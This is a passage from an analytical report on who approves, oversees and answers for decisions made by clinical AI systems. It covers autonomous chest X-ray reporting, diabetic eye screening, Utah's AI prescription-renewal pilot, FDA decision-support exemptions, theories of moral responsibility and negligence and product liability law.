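A level applies to one task in one workplace. A single product could book repeat scans by itself but leave biopsy orders for a doctor to approve, and a hospital could move it from A2 to A3 without changing its code. Liu and Liu want hospitals to write down what each system may do and under what conditions, to base that permission on evidence from the place where the system is used, and to withdraw it if the conditions are no longer met. They do not treat the higher levels as a goal.

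Liu and Liu's scale describes who approves an action but does not settle who should. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* addresses that question by sorting tasks according to risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much they depend on a physician's judgement. It leaves some tasks entirely to physicians. Nobody has yet tested whether different people using the scale would put the same system at the same level.

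### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, which has been certified in Europe since 2022, writes the final report on chest X-rays it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Its maker, Oxipit, defines autonomous reporting in *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* as a final report produced "without any involvement from a human doctor". Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy, prefers the phrase "partial autonomy" in *Autonomous Radiology AI*, because ChestLink reports only normal X-rays. That phrase fairly describes the program's limited range, but nobody approves the reports it writes within that range.

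The range of cases for autonomous reporting is narrow. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a study in the Copenhagen region in which radiologists classed 429 X-rays as normal. ChestLink identified 120 of them, or 28% of the normal X-rays and 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. *Beyond autonomy* gives a higher share of normal X-rays, 36.4%.

Published figures also differ on the program's sensitivity, here the share of abnormal X-rays that it correctly leaves for a radiologist. Oxipit reported 99% from more than 500,000 X-rays, with no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. *Beyond autonomy* gives 99.9%. This small difference has a large effect on the share of the program's reports that are wrong. About 1,110 of the X-rays in the Copenhagen study were abnormal. If the program wrongly cleared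 1% of them, it would issue 11 false reports and 120 correct ones, so one report in 12 would be wrong. If it wrongly cleared 0.1%, about one report in 120 would be. Many of the missed abnormalities might be trivial, and the rate of false reports would be much lower in a clinic where most people's lungs are healthy.

People check ChestLink before it works alone and after its reports go out. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, Oxipit runs a clinic's own X-rays through the program before installation to see how many it can clear, then evaluates it on site before letting it work alone. Afterwards, the clinic gets daily summaries of the cases ChestLink reported. A radiologist could reread any of these, but by then the doctor who requested the X-ray may have acted on the report.

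If a program like this had cleared the first X-ray of the woman with the cough, no radiologist would have seen it. Her family doctor might still have sent her for a CT scan because the cough would not go away. That would have been a check on the program, but it would have depended on her symptoms, since the family doctor would have had only the report on the X-ray.

### Eye screening and the errors nobody sees

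Programs that screen for diabetic eye disease report abnormal results as well as normal ones. The FDA authorised the first, IDx-DR, in 2018. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or retesting in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. In the trial that supported its authorisation, the program detected about 87% of people with disease serious enough to refer and correctly cleared about 91% of the others.

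Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. With a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, the program refers 87 people who have the disease and 81 who do not. Eye specialists examine all 168 and can correct the 81 false alarms. The other 13 people with the disease go home without seeing a specialist and are not due back for a year.

The eye clinic therefore shares in the decision about the patients it receives, but it cannot correct a decision not to refer someone. Every report that ChestLink issues on its own is like a decision not to refer, because a normal result gives nobody a reason to look again.

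### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American telehealth company, runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for a trial. The company and the state signed their agreement in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The service started in January 2026.

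A patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. The chatbot is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

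The original list had 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The state has since removed at least one, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal after the software has sent it. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic would thus move from A2 to A3 after its 250th patient, but only if the company first shows the state that the renewals have been consistently safe.

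In August the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The country's best-known autonomous prescriber was therefore still preparing prescriptions for doctors to approve. Fierce Healthcare also describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement calls for a review of all of them. The agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing.

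### What the first five months showed

During the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the other 9% and usually agreed with the software, so at least one physician approved 97% of the recommendations. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered the others overly cautious.

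The 97% figure came from a review process that favored a high score. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information that the chatbot had collected. If the chatbot had not asked a patient on blood thinners about black stools, a sign of bleeding, the reviewing physician would not have known whether the patient had them.

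The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, uses a better benchmark, how often physicians agree with each other, and reports that they agreed with the software about as often. The slides also announce an independent evaluation. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but an outside team that tried to trick the software had found weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

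None of this is strong evidence about how often rare disasters occur. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be a little over 1%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, because reviewers thought many referrals were unnecessary. That would save patients trouble, but the version that began working without prior approval would then be more permissive than the one physicians had reviewed.

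Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. They warned that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the concern about the first phase only. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that after that phase human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

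Doctronic argues that ordinary renewals are no better, pointing out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A chatbot that asks about side effects every time may well be more thorough than a doctor clearing a list of requests at the end of the day. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

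Utah has since approved more such pilots. It had four by October, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). One pilot, run by the company Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. It excludes antipsychotics and must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

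### How far the word "team" stretches

Hatherley's exclusion of adaptive and treatment-delivering systems does not cover these cases. ChestLink does not deliver treatment, and it does not have to be adaptive to issue a report that no radiologist has read. A defender could reply that ChestLink is still part of a team. Engineers set the confidence threshold for clearing an X-ray, the clinic tested the system, someone reads the daily summaries, and the patient's own doctor decides what to do next.

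Some of these people can affect what happens to a particular patient. The family doctor can refuse to accept a normal report when the patient is plainly ill. Pharmacists in Utah can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to a physician before handing over the drug. So even in its last phase, Doctronic would keep a human check on each patient, which ChestLink lacks. This check is limited, because the pharmacist may know the patient's other medicines but not that she developed an ulcer last month.

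The engineers, by contrast, have never heard of the patient and cannot stop her report. If designing a system were enough to share in its decisions, a vending machine would work in a team with its manufacturer. Hatherley's premise that software contributes only through shared decisions would then be true of everything anyone has built, so a patient would learn nothing from it.

Auditors are a harder case because they can find biases that clinicians on a ward cannot see, but their work mostly protects later patients. Suppose Doctronic's software makes ten harmful renewals in a month. If physicians review a random 10% of renewals, they have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they review 5%, the chance is about 40%. Seeing one may be enough to make them stop and investigate, which is a good reason to have auditors, but the other patients will still have had the wrong drug.

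It is clearer to call this oversight and to keep "team" for people who can question, correct or block what happens in the case at hand. By that definition, ChestLink issues its reports on normal X-rays outside the team, though the family doctor may bring one back to it. Doctronic's prescription renewals are part of the team's work during the first phase and a borderline case later.

### Signing without reading

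The opposite problem arises when a person approves every case without paying attention to any of them. A physician who had two hours to approve 300 prescription renewals prepared by software would have 24 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the record. She could confirm the name and dose, but she would not have time to check the drug against the patient's kidney tests or notice an odd answer to a question about dizziness.

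This system is A3 in practice, although the hospital describes it as A2. It formally qualifies as A2 because no prescription goes out without her signature. But Liu and Liu require informed approval, and hers is not informed, so the software is in fact making the decision.

Nominal review of this kind can be more dangerous than openly delegating decisions to the software. Utah officials know that nobody will approve Doctronic's later renewals one by one, so the agreement provides for sampling, a limited list of drugs and rules for calling a physician. Hospital managers who believe their physician is reading everything have less reason to set up such safeguards. They could even take the near-perfect match between the physician's decisions and the software's as evidence that the software is ready to work alone.

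One clause in the Utah agreement nearly writes nominal review into the rules. The state's licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deals with the patient. The clause accurately describes the clinician's role, and it would be unfair to punish someone for failing to examine a patient they were never expected to meet. But a pharmacist or patient who sees a doctor's name on a prescription will probably assume the doctor thought about it.

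*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends placing human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, instead of adding a "nominal final review." The physician with 300 renewals could, for example, let the software renew hay fever tablets by itself and spend her two hours on the 20 patients who take blood thinners. She would approve fewer prescriptions but actually review more of them, with six minutes for each patient.

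### How US device law draws the line

American law does not use execution authority to decide which software needs regulation. Software meant for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA oversees it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

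1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
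4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

A lung nodule detector fails the first condition because it analyses images, even if a radiologist reads every scan. The law therefore regulates plenty of software that only advises. ChestLink and the eye-screening program would fail the first condition for the same reason. The oesophageal tool could plausibly qualify if someone sold it in the United States, because it works from facts in the patient's record, ranks several treatments and shows what influenced each prediction. Software that acts with no professional involved cannot use the exemption, since nobody receives its recommendation.

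The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It had previously held that software offering a single recommendation failed the third condition, because a professional should have options to choose from. It still holds that software giving a specific directive fails this condition. But it now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

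The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues gives the change some support, because physicians did no better with several options than with one. The change is also easy to undo, because the FDA has only chosen not to enforce a rule that Congress left in place.

Urgency still counts against an exemption. The FDA no longer considers it under the third condition, as National Law Review points out. But under the fourth, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision remains a device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours is a device. An alarm like Sepsis Watch would probably count as a device too. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's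 Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

Doctronic does not fit easily into this scheme. The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, and Doctronic's chatbot talks to patients. The company regards its work as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot. If the company is right, software could avoid the device rules by taking over more of the doctor's job. That would be strange, because the law exempts software on the grounds that a doctor checks it.

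### Whether a chance to review means that anyone does

The fourth condition concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language which data the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and which patients it may not suit. It also recommends that the output show what is missing or unusual in the patient's record. This information is useful to doctors who read it, but the software stays exempt even if a doctor spends only three seconds on a recommendation.

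A physician with 300 prescription renewals to review has no more time for each patient than a doctor in an emergency. The FDA accepts a shortage of time as a reason to regulate software when the patient's condition causes the shortage, but not when hospital staffing does.

The exemption spares software the scrutiny that devices receive on the grounds that a professional can review its advice, but nobody has to show that the professional did. There is a reasonable defence of this. The FDA regulates products, and it would be odd if a program's status as a device depended on whether a clinic had enough doctors. Makers cannot control how many cases a hospital gives each physician. The FDA also says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation. Such a test would at least show that the information makes sense to users, though not that they review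 it in practice.

Evidence that physicians are reviewing a system's recommendations has to come from their behavior. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the renewals the software recommended, which suggests that they were reading the recommendations. To test the physician with 300 renewals, a hospital could slip 20 unsafe ones into her list and intercept them before they reached the pharmacy. If she signed 18 of them, the hospital would know that her approval was not an effective safeguard.

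## Who is morally responsible for a decision made together

Suppose the physician with 300 prescription renewals to approve in two hours signs one for a drug that damages the patient's kidneys. People who call her responsible could mean several different things.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. If a clinician signs a prescription that software prepared, and her manager gives her 24 seconds for each patient, then the clinician, the software and the manager all have causal responsibility for the prescription. Blameworthiness means deserving criticism or punishment for what happened. A role also carries duties that exist before anything goes wrong, such as the duty in this case to check the patient's kidney tests before approving the drug. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. *Accountability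 Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of accountability that covers failures to act as well as actions.

One kind of responsibility can apply without the others. The hospital's chief executive may have to explain the injury at an inquiry without having caused it. A doctor who skips the kidney tests has failed in a duty even if the patient's kidneys turn out healthy. The software helped cause the injury, but blaming it makes no sense. Blaming a doctor because she signed the decision therefore requires explaining why signing it makes her blameworthy.

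### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually treat knowledge and control as the two conditions for blame. In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) use a version in which people are responsible for the consequences of an action only if they acted voluntarily and a reasonable person could have foreseen them.

Ignorance is often no excuse, because the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A physician who had time to open the kidney tests cannot defend herself by saying she never looked. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that people in charge need not have foreseen the exact mistake. Some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. For example, a manager who allows 24 seconds for each prescription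 should expect somebody to sign a bad one.

Opacity makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. Smith and colleagues describe a model that predicted who would die of pneumonia but was never used on patients. It rated people with asthma as lower-risk than others. In the hospitals' records they had died less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who saw just the score could not tell that it depended on that treatment. She would still know that pneumonia is dangerous for someone with asthma, so Smith and colleagues think that she and the developer could both be responsible if she sent such a patient home. She would have a much better excuse if the model had made a mistake that no medical training could reveal.

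Each person has less control over a decision when others influence it. Smith and colleagues imagine that NICE has approved a system, the hospital has paid for it, the doctor's insurer expects her to use it and the patient has asked for it. She can still refuse, but she would have to justify herself to all of them. In a team, each member also controls only part of the decision. A radiologist can correct the reading of a scan but usually needs colleagues' agreement to change the treatment plan.

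### A wrong recommendation at the tumour board

*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) examines these problems through a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer. This neural network, trained on doctors' past decisions, scores possible treatments, including surgery, radiotherapy and drugs, and lists similar earlier patients. In one example, it recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy, a clinician follows the recommendation, and the patient is seriously harmed because her general health made surgery risky. The clinician may even have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before.

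Blame is harder to place when a whole meeting is involved. Suppose doctors at another hospital diagnosed the patient with heart failure, but the record the system reads does not mention it. The system gives surgery the highest score. The radiologist and the pathologist correctly confirm the tumour's size and type. The oncologist had radiotherapy in mind but drops the idea when she sees the score. A nurse has noticed that the patient gets out of breath crossing the waiting room, but does not speak up. The checks before the operation rely on the same incomplete record. The surgeon operates, and the patient has a heart attack.

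Writers on responsibility have four names for what can go wrong here.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. The term comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he argued in 2004 that the less people can control a complex technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. The heart attack is probably not an example, because several people could have found out about the heart failure. The case would be closer to a responsibility gap if the system had learned a misleading pattern that neither its developers nor the doctors could reasonably have detected.

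Thompson's "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contribute to a result. The oncologist and the nurse kept quiet, and somebody failed to request the other hospital's letters. Each fault was small and ordinary, but together they led to a heart attack. Thompson points out that even after we have blamed everyone for their own part, the harm can be greater than the total blame.

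Responsibility is diffused when several parties could each be held responsible and none clearly is. A surgeon, for example, may think that checking the patient's history is the coordinator's job, while the coordinator assumes that the system will flag anything missing. Bleher and Braun compare this to the bystander effect, in which people who witness an emergency do nothing because each expects someone else to act. They think a responsibility gap can arise when an organisation manages this diffusion badly, but is not an unavoidable result of using AI.

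A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the sepsis alarm at Duke. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. At the tumour board, the person blamed would most likely be the surgeon, whose name is on the operation.

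In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves the blame; with many hands, many people each deserve a little of it; with diffusion, nobody knows whose job it was; and in a crumple zone, the wrong person gets all the blame. The distinction matters because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, a hospital could end diffusion by declaring that the surgeon answers for everything the system recommends, but if the surgeon can't check the recommendations, this creates a crumple zone.

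### Whether the clinician should answer for everything

Many people think the clinician should remain fully responsible because they see software as one more adviser. Doctors have always taken advice from colleagues and laboratories, and the doctor in charge has always had the job of spotting bad advice.

For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues interviewed Dutch cardiologists and patients in 2020 and 2021 about a planned system for ruling out narrowed heart arteries. Ten of the 11 cardiologists and 11 of the 20 patients said that the clinician should stay fully responsible. One patient thought this would keep doctors alert. But some clinicians doubted that full responsibility was fair when a system is neither fully transparent nor perfectly accurate. One cardiologist also made an exception that reflects the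 control condition, saying that doctors would no longer be responsible if a strict rule left them no choice, such as by requiring one action for scores above six and another for scores below it.

Smith and colleagues reply that a doctor cannot question an opaque system as she would a colleague, although the hospital bought it to find things that doctors miss. She is at fault if she follows a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one. She could therefore reasonably refuse to use the system, and patients would then lose whatever benefits it has.

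This is a good reply for errors that only someone with access to the model could find. It is much weaker for the heart failure, which the surgeon could have discovered by talking to the patient. Smith and colleagues also rely partly on the idea that a system's recommendations change as it learns, which does not apply to locked systems. They accept that their argument is weaker if a system can provide adequate explanations, though they doubt that complex systems ever will.

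A system's opacity alone may not excuse the clinician who uses it. Bleher and Braun discuss the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors' own reasoning is often hard to explain, and that evidence of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribe drugs whose chemistry they couldn't describe, and they are still held responsible for prescribing one to the wrong patient. But the comparison works only if somebody has tested the system as thoroughly as the drug.

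### Bringing in the developer and the hospital

Smith and colleagues want developers to share the responsibility. They follow Whitby (2015), who holds in *Automating medicine the ethical way* that if an AI system gives inappropriate advice, "its designers and builders must share responsibility for any unfortunate medical consequences".

Smith and colleagues apply the two conditions for blame to the company. Nobody forces it to sell medical software, so it acts voluntarily. It can also foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that a busy clinician will sometimes believe it. The company may not be able to predict which patients will receive bad advice, but it knows some will. Smith and colleagues call such errors "foreseeably unforeseeable". They add that a company that sets out to influence patients' treatment takes on a duty of care towards those patients, much as a clinician does.

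Developers often say that their product only informs a decision. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson, the company's cancer program, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". They object that a company cannot advertise a system as better than doctors at finding the right answer and then expect doctors to catch all its mistakes. A warning to users removes only some of the company's responsibility, because the company knows that clinicians will miss some mistakes.

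This seems right, but it leaves open who in the company is responsible, since it may be impossible to tell which engineer's work led to a particular recommendation. Smith and colleagues suggest treating the company as a group that can itself be responsible. Each party's share would depend on what it did in the case, judged by criteria that developers and clinicians had agreed on before anyone used the system.

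The hospital also shares moral responsibility, because it made two decisions that neither the surgeon nor the developer controlled. For the tumour board, it chose a system that could not read letters from other hospitals, and it decided how many minutes the team would have for each patient.

Staff who work with these systems appear to combine the two views. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at one NHS trust in the West Midlands of England. Twenty-eight said that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 said that developers or the institution should share accountability. So at least 11 people must have held both opinions, which are compatible because someone can have the main responsibility without having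 all of it.

The interviews also show where the arrangements are unclear. A doctor who signs treatment orders wondered "how much of that blame falls on the developers" when the AI's advice is wrong. A developer asked whether a patient placed too low in a queue would count as a user error or an algorithmic fault, and wanted an agreed procedure for reporting such cases. Clinicians worried that the trust's process for investigating serious incidents did not include the AI's logs. Without the logs, an investigator might see the doctor's signature but not the recommendation that led to it. (These are the views of volunteers at a single trust, and no patients took part.)

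### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that AI creates any responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, whom Bleher and Braun discuss, points out that we already assign responsibility in complicated situations. For example, if a dog bites a visitor, we hold the owner responsible, even if the owner did not control the dog at that moment and could not have foreseen the bite.

The example shows that somebody can always be made to pay or answer for a harm, but not that somebody always deserves blame. We might make the owner of a gentle old dog pay the visitor's medical bill while agreeing that the owner did nothing wrong. The comparison also fits the hospital better than the doctor, because the owner chose the dog and could have kept it on a lead, while a doctor often has to use whatever system the hospital bought.

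Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, make a more cautious objection about joint actions in general. They think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility can in principle disappear when people act together. This warning is useful to investigators, because in the tumour board case, saying "the AI missed it" would have hidden at least three people who could have acted differently. But it would be just as hasty to assume that someone is always to blame. If everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, nobody was to blame, though the hospital still owes the patient an explanation and help.

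### Whether sharing lets everyone off

Shared responsibility could lead each party to do less. If the surgeon, the hospital and the developer are all responsible for the patient's safety, each can hope that one of the others has checked.

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. Part of this worry comes from assuming instead that blame is a fixed amount they must divide. If two nurses both skip the check on a fatal dose, each has failed completely in the same duty, so their blame is not halved. Likewise, the developer's fault need not reduce the surgeon's. Compensation is different because the shares have to add up to what the patient is owed.

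People may still behave as if it does, so the worry also needs a practical answer. Thompson proposes assigning duties in advance. After a failure, investigators should find out what individuals did wrong and what was wrong with the organisation. The organisation should then appoint specific people to watch for such defects and correct them. If there is another failure and those people have not done so, everyone will know whom to blame, however many others contributed.

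Thompson illustrates the alternative with the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared". Readers who wanted to reform the agencies could not tell from this who had failed to share the information or whose job needed to change. A hospital report stating that "the patient's history was not available to the system" would have the same fault.

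At the tumour board, the hospital could make one named person responsible for confirming that the record includes illnesses treated elsewhere. The developer could name someone who must tell hospitals what the system cannot take into account. These duties are separate, so neither person can assume that the other is doing their job. Bagave and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to distribute responsibilities clearly or share them, and they favour joint accountability to avoid scapegoating. A hospital can do both by giving people separate tasks and expecting all of them to help explain what went wrong.

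Assigning duties in advance works only for dangers somebody has thought of. It can also create a new crumple zone if the hospital appoints a junior doctor to oversee a system she has no power to switch off. Thompson recognises this problem and says that people with such duties need enough information and independence to carry them out.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether the way responsibility is assigned affects how well physicians use AI. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed five easy and five difficult written cases from the question bank of the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and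 rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change theirs.

The researchers told one group that the physician had full responsibility, and another that the physician and the AI's developers had equal responsibility. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no instructions about responsibility.

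| Group | Final diagnoses that were correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The dynamic group clearly did better than the control group, by 12.5 percentage points. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. The equal group was less accurate than the control group, though this could be due to chance, and its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely.

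The equal and dynamic groups started with similar accuracy and changed their diagnoses about equally often, so the dynamic group must have made better changes. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians with equal responsibility may have left some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

The result gives some support to the worry about sharing responsibility, at least when sharing means a vague half-and-half split. It does not test Thompson's proposal, because nobody in the equal group had a separate duty. It also does not support the Dutch patient's hope that full responsibility keeps doctors alert, but the test was weak because the physicians were reading statements on a screen and no patient or career was at risk.

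It is also unclear how much responsibility had to do with the dynamic group's success. A reminder that appears during a disagreement makes people stop, and a message asking them to reread the case might have worked as well. Like the rule of disagreement, such a reminder would not catch errors on which the physician and the AI agree, and physicians may come to ignore it. Even so, a hospital could try it cheaply. The trial shows which instructions make physicians more accurate, but it does not settle who deserves blame when they are wrong.

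### Measuring what the person contributes

Arguments about responsibility often assume that the person in charge has a real effect on the decision. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure that effect. For simple choices between two options, the person's share is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's decision and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of the decision, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about it beforehand. A decision that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the system's output. The person's share is zero if the observer can always predict the decision from the output, and 100% if the output gives no information about the decision.

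Suppose a system recommends surgery for half of its patients and radiotherapy for the rest, and a doctor departs from both recommendations equally often.

| How often the doctor departs from the recommendation | Uncertainty that remains | Doctor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 bits | 0% |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 10% of cases | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| 50% of cases | 1 bit | 100% |

The share rises quickly because an observer cannot tell in advance which patients the doctor will treat differently. But a large share is not necessarily good. A doctor who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 100%, while a careful doctor who examined every patient independently and nearly always agreed with an accurate system would score close to zero.

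Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students, who judged whether rectangles of varying height represented defective factory products. A simulated system helped them by showing a red or green signal. For students who were poor at the task and had an accurate system, the ideal share was 12%, but their actual share averaged 46%. They relied too much on their own judgement, and told good products from bad ones less well than the system could have alone. In the other three combinations of student and system, the actual share was within about 13 percentage points of the ideal.

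If a hospital gives a doctor a system far more accurate than she is, the best way to use it may leave her with very little influence on the outcome. Calling her fully responsible then describes her role but not how much she affected the outcome. However, the measure of influence cannot be used to divide the blame for one patient's injury, because it is an average over many decisions and ignores people's duties.

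The physician with 300 prescription renewals has no share in the decisions if she signs everything the software prepares. That would be a poor excuse if her job was to read the prescriptions and she had time to do it. She did not have time, so much of the blame moves to the manager who drew up the list. She still had a duty to tell somebody that she could not do the job safely.

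## Who is legally liable when the decision harms a patient

A manager who gives a physician 300 renewals to approve in two hours may deserve most of the blame for a bad one, but a patient who wants compensation needs a claim that a court will recognise, and there are usually three. She can sue the clinician for negligence, meaning careless treatment that caused her harm. She can sue the hospital, either because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence (vicarious liability) or because the hospital itself was careless, for example in buying software that nobody had tested. She can also sue the software's maker for selling a defective product (product liability).

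### A missed tumour

Suppose a program rates a nodule as low-risk in the woman with the cough. The physician accepts the rating and sends her home without a biopsy. Fourteen months later, she learns that the nodule was cancer and has spread.

To win against the physician, the patient has to show harm, fault and a clear causal link. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* sets out these conditions for radiologists in Europe. Fault depends on what a competent colleague would have done with the same scan. A missed cancer does not prove fault, because careful radiologists miss some too, but it is hard to convince a court of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that even jurors can see an abnormality once somebody points it out, and that they are reluctant to excuse a specialist who did not see it. If the nodule had obviously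 spiky edges, the program's rating is no defence. If it was faint and the program had done well in tests, the physician may have acted reasonably.

A claim can fail on causation even when the fault is clear. In England, a patient has to show that prompt treatment would probably have prevented the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had dismissed a man's lump as harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected his claim because he probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance.

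If the physician is an employee, the hospital pays for her negligence, as is normal in the NHS. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, which makes this vicarious liability harder to establish. The hospital may also have been at fault itself. NICE advised hospitals to use nodule software only in research when a patient's symptoms suggest cancer, so a hospital that used it on this woman outside a study would have to explain why, even if the physician did nothing wrong.

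To win a claim against the maker under English law, the patient would have to prove that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the maker was careless. One missed cancer would not be enough, because no detector finds them all. She would need evidence that, for example, the program underrates hazy nodules and the company never warned anyone. Her claim might still fail, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods", and lawyers disagree about whether that includes software sold without a physical product. American patients may struggle to find out how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, or to prove that the product caused the bad outcome, according to the law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted by the news site Medical Brief.

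### The same tumour, with the roles reversed

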